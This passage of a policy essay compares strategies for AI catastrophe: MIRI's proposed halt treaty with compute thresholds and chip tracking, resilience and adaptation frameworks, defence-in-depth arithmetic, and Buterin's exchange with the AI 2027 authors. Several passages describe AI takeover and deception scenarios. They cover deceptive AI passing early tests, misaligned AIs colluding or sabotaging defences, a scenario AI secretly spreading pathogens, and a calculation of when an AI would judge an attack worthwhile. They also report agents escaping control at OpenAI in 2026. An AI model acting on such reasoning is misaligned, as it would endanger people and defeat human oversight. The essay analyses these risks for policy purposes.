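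The two views also lead people to interpret the incidents of 2026 differently. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Someone who holds the continuum view could call these bounded failures that people survived and can learn from. Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. He compared company safety teams to alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work.

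### What to do before the system exists

If a superhuman AI cannot be corrected after it goes wrong, nearly all the useful work has to happen before anyone runs it. The obvious candidate is first-attempt research, which would justify confidence in a system in advance. MIRI thinks this research is necessary but doubts that it can succeed in time. It says aligning superhuman AI could easily take several generations of researchers. It also doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would recognise a correct solution, because too few people can tell good proposals from bad ones and many have an incentive to oversell their own. MIRI's first priority is therefore buying time.

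Buying time requires governments to be able to stop AI development, a capacity MIRI calls an off switch. Governments would have to find out who is building advanced AI, track AI chips, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, including light regulation like today's and countries threatening sabotage to hold one another back. The team considers the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in every case except the one where governments build an off switch and then use it to halt development.

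Protective measures rank much lower. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the weaknesses of two. Governments could make every DNA synthesis laboratory check that it isn't producing something dangerous, but one laboratory anywhere might break the rules for a high enough price, and a clever AI might get a dangerous sequence past the check. Companies could use AI to strengthen internet security, but weak AIs would fix only superficial faults, and an AI able to close every gap that a superintelligence could find would almost surely be dangerous itself. Even if both measures worked perfectly, a superintelligence could buy robots and build a secret laboratory, or start a religion. They conclude that hardening the world against even the foreseeable attacks would be the hardest thing humanity has ever done, and almost surely wouldn't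 work.

That ranking concerns attacks by a superhuman AI. The same laboratory checks might well stop a human criminal using a weaker model, but preventing that kind of attack does little good if nearly all the expected harm comes from total failure. Stockpiles and recovery plans also rank low, because nobody would be left in a position to use them after such a failure.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

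MIRI's governance team has drafted a treaty to show what a halt could look like. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its fifteen articles, which are written for the United States and China at first, with other countries joining later. The two governments would run an executive council that decides by unanimous consent, and a technical body would carry out monitoring and inspections.

The limits depend on how much computation developers use to train a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic:

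- Above 10^22 FLOP, developers would have to report a training run, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and accept monitoring that could pause it.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the treaty would ban post-training, the further training that developers give an existing model.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it would ban all training, with possible exceptions for specialised systems such as medical ones.

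These limits are well below the compute now used to train leading models. OpenAI used more than 10^25 FLOP, over ten times the highest limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By 2025, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP. The draft would let companies keep using today's safe applications but would stop them from training general-purpose successors in the usual way.

Enforcement relies mainly on tracking chips, which is much easier than tracking software. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML produces. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at full capacity would take about a week to reach the threshold for reporting and about two years to reach the one for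 the total ban. A small group that hid its chips would therefore make slow progress with current methods.

Better methods would weaken these limits by letting developers train a dangerous system with less computation. The draft therefore also restricts some research, including work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that greatly reduce the computation needed. The technical body could revise the thresholds, and in an emergency its director could revise them for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

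Because the two countries don't trust each other, the draft provides for short-notice inspections, protection for whistleblowers and continued spying by national intelligence agencies. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superhuman AI. Members could impose sanctions on a state or group that tried to build it anyway and, in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

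Whether that last provision seems justified depends heavily on the severity distribution one expects. Someone who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone may accept some risk of war to prevent it, while someone who thinks total failure very unlikely could reasonably see a strike on another nuclear power's data centre as the greater danger.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) says that its proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective and the political will does not yet exist. MIRI expects governments to reach such an agreement in stages, if at all. The United States and China might start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They could then set up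 secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs, before negotiating limits that each could verify.

Other campaigners want a narrower ban. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, argues that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction. His group's draft American bill would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development for defence and economic competition. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reports that Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems and would rather see researchers work on specialised uses such as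 cancer research and safer self-driving cars. A narrower ban would cost the economy less, but officials would have to decide which general-purpose systems were on the way to superintelligence.

### Disagreements among people who accept the stakes

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. A person can support a halt with much less confidence than that. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes three main ways to avoid catastrophe. Technical obstacles might stop AI before it can overpower humanity, alignment might turn out to be easy, or governments might impose a moratorium. He gives easy alignment somewhat more credence than Yudkowsky and Soares do, mainly because everyone may be confused about such a hard question. But he isn't willing to bet humanity's future on technical obstacles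 or easy alignment, and he asks opponents of a moratorium to say how likely they think each of those is.

Others who fear total failure put more hope in technical work. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has two endings. In one, the leading company races ahead and AI kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down, shuts off a misaligned system, returns to a weaker one and builds safer successors whose reasoning people can read. The second ending is possible only if developers can detect and correct misalignment when AI is already very capable, and MIRI thinks they probably can't.

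The two camps also differ over political tactics. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who think a moderate approach keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might act on a blunt one.

People with similar fears disagree about whether one company should pause alone. Alexander has argued against unilateral pauses. Geoffrey Irving replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company could stop training, move its staff to alignment and product work, and start again if no rival followed. He thinks this may be easier to arrange than an agreement to pause only if others do, because such an agreement would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about rivals' intentions, which they rarely do. MIRI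 thinks a pause by one cautious company does nothing to stop the incautious ones.

### People harmed by smaller disasters

Critics say these priorities neglect people whom AI is harming now or will harm soon. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that sceptics complain that talk of doomsday distracts from AI's more immediate effects and could lead to rules that favour the biggest companies. For example, a ban on systems that do not yet exist would not help a hospital that has lost its records in an AI-assisted attack.

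MIRI answers that an off switch would also help with what it calls "limited AI mishaps". Its examples are bots spreading false information during a public health emergency and AIs stuck in loops that generate enough traffic to slow the internet. It expects that without an off switch, officials would lose time to confusion, legal challenges and arguments over who is in charge, and would cause needless damage when they did act. MIRI also says governments should work on strengthening critical infrastructure during a halt.

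This answer covers only some of the people the critics have in mind. Officials could shut down AIs running in monitored data centres, but they couldn't easily reach a model that a criminal had copied to an ordinary computer. The treaty would also leave today's models in use, along with whatever harm they do. It would protect the hospital from attackers with much more capable models, since developers could no longer train such models. Otherwise, the view does give smaller disasters a low priority. Someone who accepts MIRI's odds thinks the hospital's patients will most likely die if there is no halt, so better protection against today's criminals would give them only a few more years.

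## The continuum view and the priorities that follow from it

People who hold the continuum view would make protecting the hospital and its patients a high priority, because they expect most AI harm to come from attacks and accidents of that size. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for acting on this expectation in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, powerful technologies that people adopted over decades and kept under control.

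Their position differs slightly from the continuum view as defined here. They don't forecast a run of mid-scale disasters, and they think that if AI resembles earlier technologies, its slower harms, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, will matter far more than catastrophes. But they also propose a way to handle catastrophic risks that suits a world of survivable disasters.

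### Resilience as the main defence

Narayanan and Kapoor use Marchant and Stevens's list of four ways to govern a new technology. A government can analyse risks in advance, restrict the technology as a precaution, make people pay for the harm they cause, or build resilience.

The first two require knowledge that people rarely have before a system is in use. For example, Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it depended on information that arrived too late to help. Making people pay for the harm they cause works better, but it is often hard to prove what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

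In the essay, resilience includes anything done beforehand that limits the damage from a shock or stops it from causing harm. For example, if thieves copy a powerful model, nobody is hurt immediately, and what happens next depends on how well banks and power companies have protected themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most of these protections to sit outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketing department or a thief will send it. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training already stop fraudsters, and could also stop those who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on similar outside defences against misaligned AI. They add that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them as quickly as possible, its owners would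 switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about Before and After directly challenges this, since a deceptive AI would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem. They think developers have the advantage because they can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to help detect it.

They sort policies for resilience into four groups:

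- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and skill, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to disclose more
- setting up specific protections, such as early warning systems, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and control over it, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

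They expect the first three groups to help whatever happens with AI. The fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. That readiness would help little if the point of no return came without warning, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Reducing uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected-value calculations of the kind a funder might use to choose between alignment research and vaccine stockpiles. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can work out odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor known rules to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

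The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether it will happen.

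They therefore want governments to fund better evidence. Little is known about how criminals use AI, and the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it mostly contains incidents that journalists found newsworthy. Governments could require companies to report on use and failures, and could tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help with policy decisions. They could also consider how each policy affects what people can learn about AI risks. For example, open models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, while models that stay on a company's servers make it easier to monitor users.

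Until the evidence improves, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that people with very different beliefs could accept. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licence requirement for AI developers would therefore need a stronger justification than a grant for better defences.

Policymakers still have to judge some probabilities. Anyone who recommends releasing models openly, while accepting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, has implicitly judged that risk to be small enough to take.

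### The argument against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who can build or obtain dangerous AI capabilities, through measures such as export controls, licences, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits would be very hard to enforce. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so governments would have to watch more and more people.

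They also call the strategy of keeping AI in a few hands brittle, because a country that relies on it has little protection once somebody steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. Concentration also creates dangers. If thousands of products use the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely enough to find such flaws.

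The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay and agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal. But he asked what would follow if the essay was wrong. He argued that an AI that could build better versions of itself would have no precedent, because earlier technologies such as cars never turned themselves into more powerful ones. In their reply, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan say that Thompson considers AI abnormal because its dangers can surprise even its developers. They take him to support "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products the government thinks too dangerous.

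Since Thompson didn't define the word, they suggest three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen, especially when a milder measure could deal with the risk.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

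The more of these marks a policy has, the stronger its justification should be. MIRI's proposed treaty has the first two, but it could avoid the third if national legislatures ratified it. Kapoor and Narayanan have little objection to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed through decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military confrontation. That was possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. MIRI would point to advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Kapoor and Narayanan accept chip export controls as a modest measure but think the controls delay the spread of capabilities by months at most.

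That estimate is for a world in which leading companies keep advancing and others catch up. MIRI's treaty would stop the leaders too, so there would be no new capabilities to copy. Cheaper training methods could still undermine the treaty.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to escalate. If export controls failed, governments might license every release, ban open models and limit where researchers could travel, and the next powerful technology could bring the same demands. They want supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making online. The government also restricted encryption software for fear that it would help criminals. Courts and officials later removed those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The reply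 admits that society has sometimes accepted lasting new powers, as when dynamite bombings led to more FBI surveillance.

### Why governments underinvest in resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the American federal government is bad at making the country resilient because it has accumulated too many procedures and too many people who can block a decision. Resilience requires legislators to approve funding, agencies to cooperate, and someone to get warnings and help to thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities. A president can act against a handful of AI companies much more quickly, and doing so feels fair because those companies create the risk. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

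This explanation is also a problem for their own proposal, which depends on competent government and so may fail for the same reasons. They reply that governments will need this competence for every later technology too, and will otherwise be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

A RAND paper gives governments a more self-interested motive. It describes five races between countries over AI, one of which is to manage large-scale risks. A country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

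### Measures that avoid, defend against or remedy harm

A government that chooses resilience must still decide what to do about a particular threat. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a method for finding options. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. The equivalent in climate policy is building flood defences rather than cutting emissions. They expect adaptation to become more important as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later one company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

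The method divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Developers and regulators can act at the first two stages by changing or restricting the model, and adaptation covers the other three.

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors a deceptive email to a particular person. Suppose a criminal uses AI to send such emails to staff at an arms manufacturer. The initial harm is that he gets into confidential files. The wider effect comes when he sells them to a foreign government, which uses them to copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses.

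| Kind of measure | What it prevents | What could be done |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The criminal sending the emails | Keep staff contact details private; make punishment likely enough to deter him |
| Defence | The emails getting him into the files | Train staff; flag suspicious emails; require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Remedy | The theft damaging national security | Mix false documents with the real ones; give experts less reason to work for the foreign government |

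A remedy takes effect after the initial harm, but people often have to pay for it in advance. False documents, for example, only help if the company plants them before the theft. Bernardi's AI Resilience post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests insurance or compensation for victims of ordinary financial fraud.

The same method applies to elections. Social media companies could check that new accounts belong to real people, which would make it harder to spread fake videos with bots. Tools that record where a video came from would help voters recognise the fakes that remained. If manipulation still changed a result, a government could rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

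Bernardi and colleagues also apply it to a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI. They suggest that public agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts, which would work only while officials still had the power to do so.

Society has to repeat the work as AI changes, in a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks.
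2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work.

In the phishing case, testers might find that a model writes unusually convincing emails before it is released. Companies could then compare staff training with better filters, perhaps in a controlled trial, and adopt whichever prevented more break-ins. If criminals switched to fake phone calls, the cycle would start again.

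Each step can take too long. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI Resilience cites road safety as a success because deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped. But cars had been common for decades by then, and a great many people had died. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage may be irreversible. They make no claim about how well their suggested measures would work, so a government would still need evidence on costs and effects before choosing among them.

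### How mid-scale harms could lead to total failure

Kasirzadeh's accumulative account gives even people concerned only with total failure a reason to care about mid-scale disasters. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she argues that each harm makes the next one more damaging, until a modest shock can set off a collapse. For example, people who no longer trust official information are harder to help in an emergency.

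Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has spread even in democracies. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

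One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more closely connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is mixed evidence, because societies recovered from it. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She accepts that tracking them would require better monitoring and computer simulations. Her scenario describes how a collapse could happen but does not include an estimate of how likely it is.

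A calculation with invented numbers shows how her account changes priorities. Suppose mid-scale disasters strike at random, ten times a century on average, and society needs a year to recover from each. About once a century, a disaster will strike before society has recovered from the previous one. If one in a hundred of these overlaps causes permanent collapse, the chance of collapse is about 1% a century. Halving the recovery time would cut that chance to about 0.5%. Halving the number of disasters would cut it to about 0.25%, because there would be fewer disasters and each would be less likely to overlap with another.

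In the earlier funding example, the resilience programme did nothing to prevent total failure. On the accumulative account, both prevention and fast recovery reduce that risk, so part of the long-run case for alignment research would also apply to vaccine stockpiles and spare grid equipment. The size of the benefit depends on how often overlapping disasters cause permanent collapse, which nobody knows.

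Kasirzadeh recommends two kinds of oversight. International bodies would monitor the most advanced AI development to guard against a sudden takeover. Regulators for different parts of society would share information and watch for harms that are building up, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She wants researchers to give the build-up of social harms as much attention as the failure of a superintelligent AI.

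Narayanan and Kapoor share her interest in gradual harms but consider them unlikely to be existential. They also think she relies too heavily on attackers, whereas they worry mainly about companies and governments using AI to pursue their ordinary interests.

### Objections from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become able to defeat the protections the essay relies on. It accepts that email filters and monitoring work against ordinary criminals, but argues that a superhuman opponent would be more like a national intelligence service, which can get around almost any technical precaution. An organisation facing such an opponent must also ensure that its own agents are loyal, which for AI means alignment.

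The same problem affects plans to defend against AI with AI. If the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned, they could make a deal. Defence might still work if some systems were properly aligned, but the project raises the concern that none will be.

It also rejects the idea of a separate class of speculative risks. Forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too, with a quarter of forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus putting the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more. In early 2020, some people dismissed COVID-19 because nobody had yet shown that it would spread as easily outside China as inside it. The project thinks governments should act on their best guess in such cases instead of treating uncertainty as evidence of safety.

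On nonproliferation, the paper argues that spreading AI more widely probably wouldn't help a government respond to a crisis. After a terrorist attack, officials could cut off the attackers' money more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The paper also says hardly anyone in AI safety wants to ban open models while leaving big companies alone. Rules for leading companies and treaties between countries could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment.

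Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the project about how much time institutions will have to adapt. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that most medical uses are less risky than such figures suggest. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

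They decline to answer the other objections one by one, because they think the two sides' assumptions are so different that they would talk past each other. They do explain why self-improvement worries them less. An AI that redesigned itself would still need people to give it access, money and legal permission, and those limits lie outside the system. They say keeping AI under control without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The agents that escaped control at OpenAI in 2026 are evidence against that, although the damage was recoverable.

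Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They also warn against a middle position between theirs and *AI 2027*, because a mixture of the two could contradict itself. That warning is reasonable for someone writing a forecast, but a government that is unsure which forecast to believe can still pay for protection against both, as a homeowner can insure against both fire and flood.

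## Whether resilience and recovery keep any value if AI failure is total

Funding both kinds of protection makes sense only if each could work. Resilience helps after a disaster that society survives, but an AI that had taken over might prevent any recovery. Some forms of resilience would be useless against such an AI, but others might prevent a takeover.

### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of protection against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response keeps one that has started from becoming global. The third layer, which they call resilience, lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. "Recovery" is a clearer name for this layer because "resilience" has a wider meaning in the AI debate.

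A risk causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

- c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe.
- g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, if it happens.
- e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI starts a catastrophe, a 50% chance that people then fail to contain it, and a 98% chance that humanity never recovers if they fail. The chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.98, or 4.9%. The table shows what happens if a funder improves only one layer.

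| Layer improved | Chance of failure now | Chance of extinction if that falls by a twentieth | Chance of extinction if that falls by five percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 10% | 4.66% | 2.45% |
| Response | 50% | 4.66% | 4.41% |
| Recovery | 98% | 4.66% | 4.65% |

Cutting any of the three probabilities by the same proportion does the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise funders to ask which one they could halve the most times. Because of diminishing returns, it is usually best to spread a large budget across all three layers, but a small budget may do the most good in one.

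They make an exception for a layer that almost always fails. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand or securing food for afterwards. In the AI example, recovery is the layer that almost always fails. Cutting its chance of failure by a twentieth means more than tripling humanity's chance of recovering, from 2% to 6.9%.

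A hostile AI could make even that impossible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "agency risk" to mean a danger in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody, such as an AI that kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its goals. Unlike an asteroid, such an adversary can anticipate survival plans and act against them. If the AI is also much more capable than the survivors, e may stay at 1 whatever they have prepared. The chance of extinction is then c × g, or 5%, and spending on recovery does not reduce it.

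The paper covers only extinction, but total failure also includes permanent loss of human control. People could survive in a shelter and still remain permanently under an AI's rule. For total failure, e must therefore be the chance that humans never regain control, which is at least as high as the chance that they die out.

### Emergency foods, stockpiles and shelters

The best-developed recovery plans concern food. *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a 10% loss of farm output could cause about 500 million deaths. A full-scale nuclear war could do far more damage, because smoke from burning cities might block the sun for five to ten years. The world stores about half a year's food, and storing enough to last through such a period would be slow and very expensive.

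Emergency foods that need little or no sunlight would be a cheaper solution. They include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates that planning and research would cost $26 million to $190 million in one version of its model and $10 million to $100 million in another. It cites earlier estimates that preparing for disasters that block the sun would cost $1 to $20,000 per life saved in the United States, and that preparing for a 10% loss of farm output would cost $0.20 to $400 per life saved worldwide.

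The same paper compares emergency foods with safety research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as humans. One version of the model gives about 86% confidence that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on emergency foods would do more for the long-run future than a dollar spent on AGI safety. The published abstract gives about 84%. Both percentages are uncertain. In one version, a nuclear war between Russia and the United States would destroy anywhere from 1% to 90% of humanity's long-run potential. Denkenberger and his co-authors say that uncertainty about the models significantly reduces their confidence.

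AI and crop failure are also separate risks in the comparison, where emergency foods reduce harm from nuclear winter and failed harvests but not from an AI takeover. The paper does mention one indirect link, which is that a catastrophe might leave people with worse values that AGI might then make permanent.

Shelters have similar limits. Finland and Switzerland have enough bomb shelters for all their citizens, and these are also built to withstand biological and chemical attacks. But they would hold only about 0.2% of the world's population and would protect people only while the food lasted. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe Karim Jebari's proposal for isolated underground refuges that are always occupied, and Nick Beckstead's objection that more refuges would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection.

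Moving to a safer country would not solve the problem either. *No Place to Hide* reviews how well different places would withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks but not AI takeover, and finds none resilient to all seven. Australia does best, but it would still need international trade and cooperation.

Stored food and shelters would do little against a hostile superhuman AI. In the *AI 2027* ending where everyone dies, drones kill the survivors in bunkers and on submarines. The same supplies could save millions of lives if a takeover attempt failed, or if a terrorist used AI to design a crop disease. They might also keep people alive if an AI took control but did not try to kill them, though the food would not help them regain control.

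### Biodefence and hardened networks

Biodefence could work earlier, by making an attack fail. *The Four Pillars* (2025) sets out a plan to protect people from any engineered pathogen, including ones nobody has thought of. The plan starts from physical facts that an attacker cannot change: a pathogen has to enter the body to cause harm, and to cause a catastrophe it has to spread widely, which makes it detectable.

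The first pillar is protective equipment, mainly reusable rubber respirators that cost under $50 and filter out at least 99% of particles. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one that filters air in both directions, the healthy person should breathe in about one ten-thousandth as many particles as without them. Supplying 30 million key workers in the United States might cost less than $500 million. The second pillar is turning ordinary buildings into clean spaces with ultraviolet light, air filters or disinfectant vapours. Working out how people could do this within two weeks might cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

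The third pillar is early detection, which would cost less than about $100 million a year. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so to get a month's warning, officials would have to detect the pathogen by the time it had infected about 0.1% of people. The fourth, rapid development of vaccines and drugs, would follow once scientists had identified the threat. The plan's author thinks the first three might be achievable by the end of 2027 for under $1 billion.

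Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran biosecurity grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed the plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The host said the team believed the plan could cut the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by at least half. That estimate doesn't cover AI takeover, and *The Four Pillars* discusses AI only as a tool that could help people design pathogens, detect them or protect buildings against them.

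The plan could still matter in a takeover, because respirators filter a superhuman AI's virus as well as a terrorist's. But they protect only against things people breathe in, so an AI that expected them to work could use drones instead.

Hardened computer networks protect against a different part of a takeover. An AI starts on machines that people own and may need to break into others to copy itself, steal money or control factories. Better security could stop a moderately capable AI from doing any of this, but it would help less if the AI's owners had already given it access to the other machines.

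### Backup institutions and communications

Governments can also prepare to keep working when their usual systems fail. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend that officials keep emergency teams ready, write plans they can carry out quickly, and make sure the disaster cannot disable those plans. For example, a plan for a power cut shouldn't exist only on a computer. *No Place to Hide* finds that decentralised systems, good government and self-sufficiency in food help in many kinds of catastrophe, although they can conflict.

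A backup helps against a misaligned AI only if it doesn't depend on that AI. If a defence ministry and its emergency headquarters take advice from the same model, both may get the same false reassurance. A government could avoid this dependence by keeping radios and paper records that no AI controls, and by authorising officials to shut down data centres when normal communications fail. The officials would have to act before the point of no return, after which nobody could carry out the order.

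### Buterin's case that a prepared world is harder to take over

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for a much larger role for resilience. He accepts for the sake of argument that superhuman AI arrives as fast as it does in the AI 2027 scenario. He objects that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029.

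In the scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens in 2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin thinks a well-prepared world could spoil this plan. He suggests that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Devices that constantly read the genetic material in the air could reveal the infection before the AI triggered it. His figures are rough guesses, and the measures would work only if most people had them.

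He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Programmers could use AI to find and fix flaws before they release their software, so he expects attackers to eventually run out of useful flaws. People could also use their own AI to check what a more persuasive AI told them. Their AI could be somewhat less capable than the persuasive one, because they would also have their own judgement.

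Buterin says his defences depend on three conditions. Consensus-1 must not control every police force and army, be able to hack every country's defences at once, or control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He also admits that his biological defences wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules).

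He thinks a good chance of an attack partly failing might deter an AI that already had a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that humans would win easily. Suppose an AI values its current position at 80, complete control at 100 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 80%. Defences that lowered this chance from 95% to 70% would deter the attack, even though they would probably fail to stop it if it happened. Deterrence would be much weaker if the AI expected its developers to replace it soon. Its current position might then be worth only 20, and a 70% chance of success would be more than enough to justify attacking.

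### How the authors of AI 2027 and others replied

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, reposted Vitalik Buterin's essay on LessWrong with his replies. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, such as a bioweapon, if a rival company had an aligned AI. But he expects no such company to exist by then. In the scenario, nobody has learned to make AI loyal to anyone, and the leading companies have absorbed or beaten their competitors. The AIs building the world's defences would therefore be misaligned too, and could sabotage the defences that mattered.

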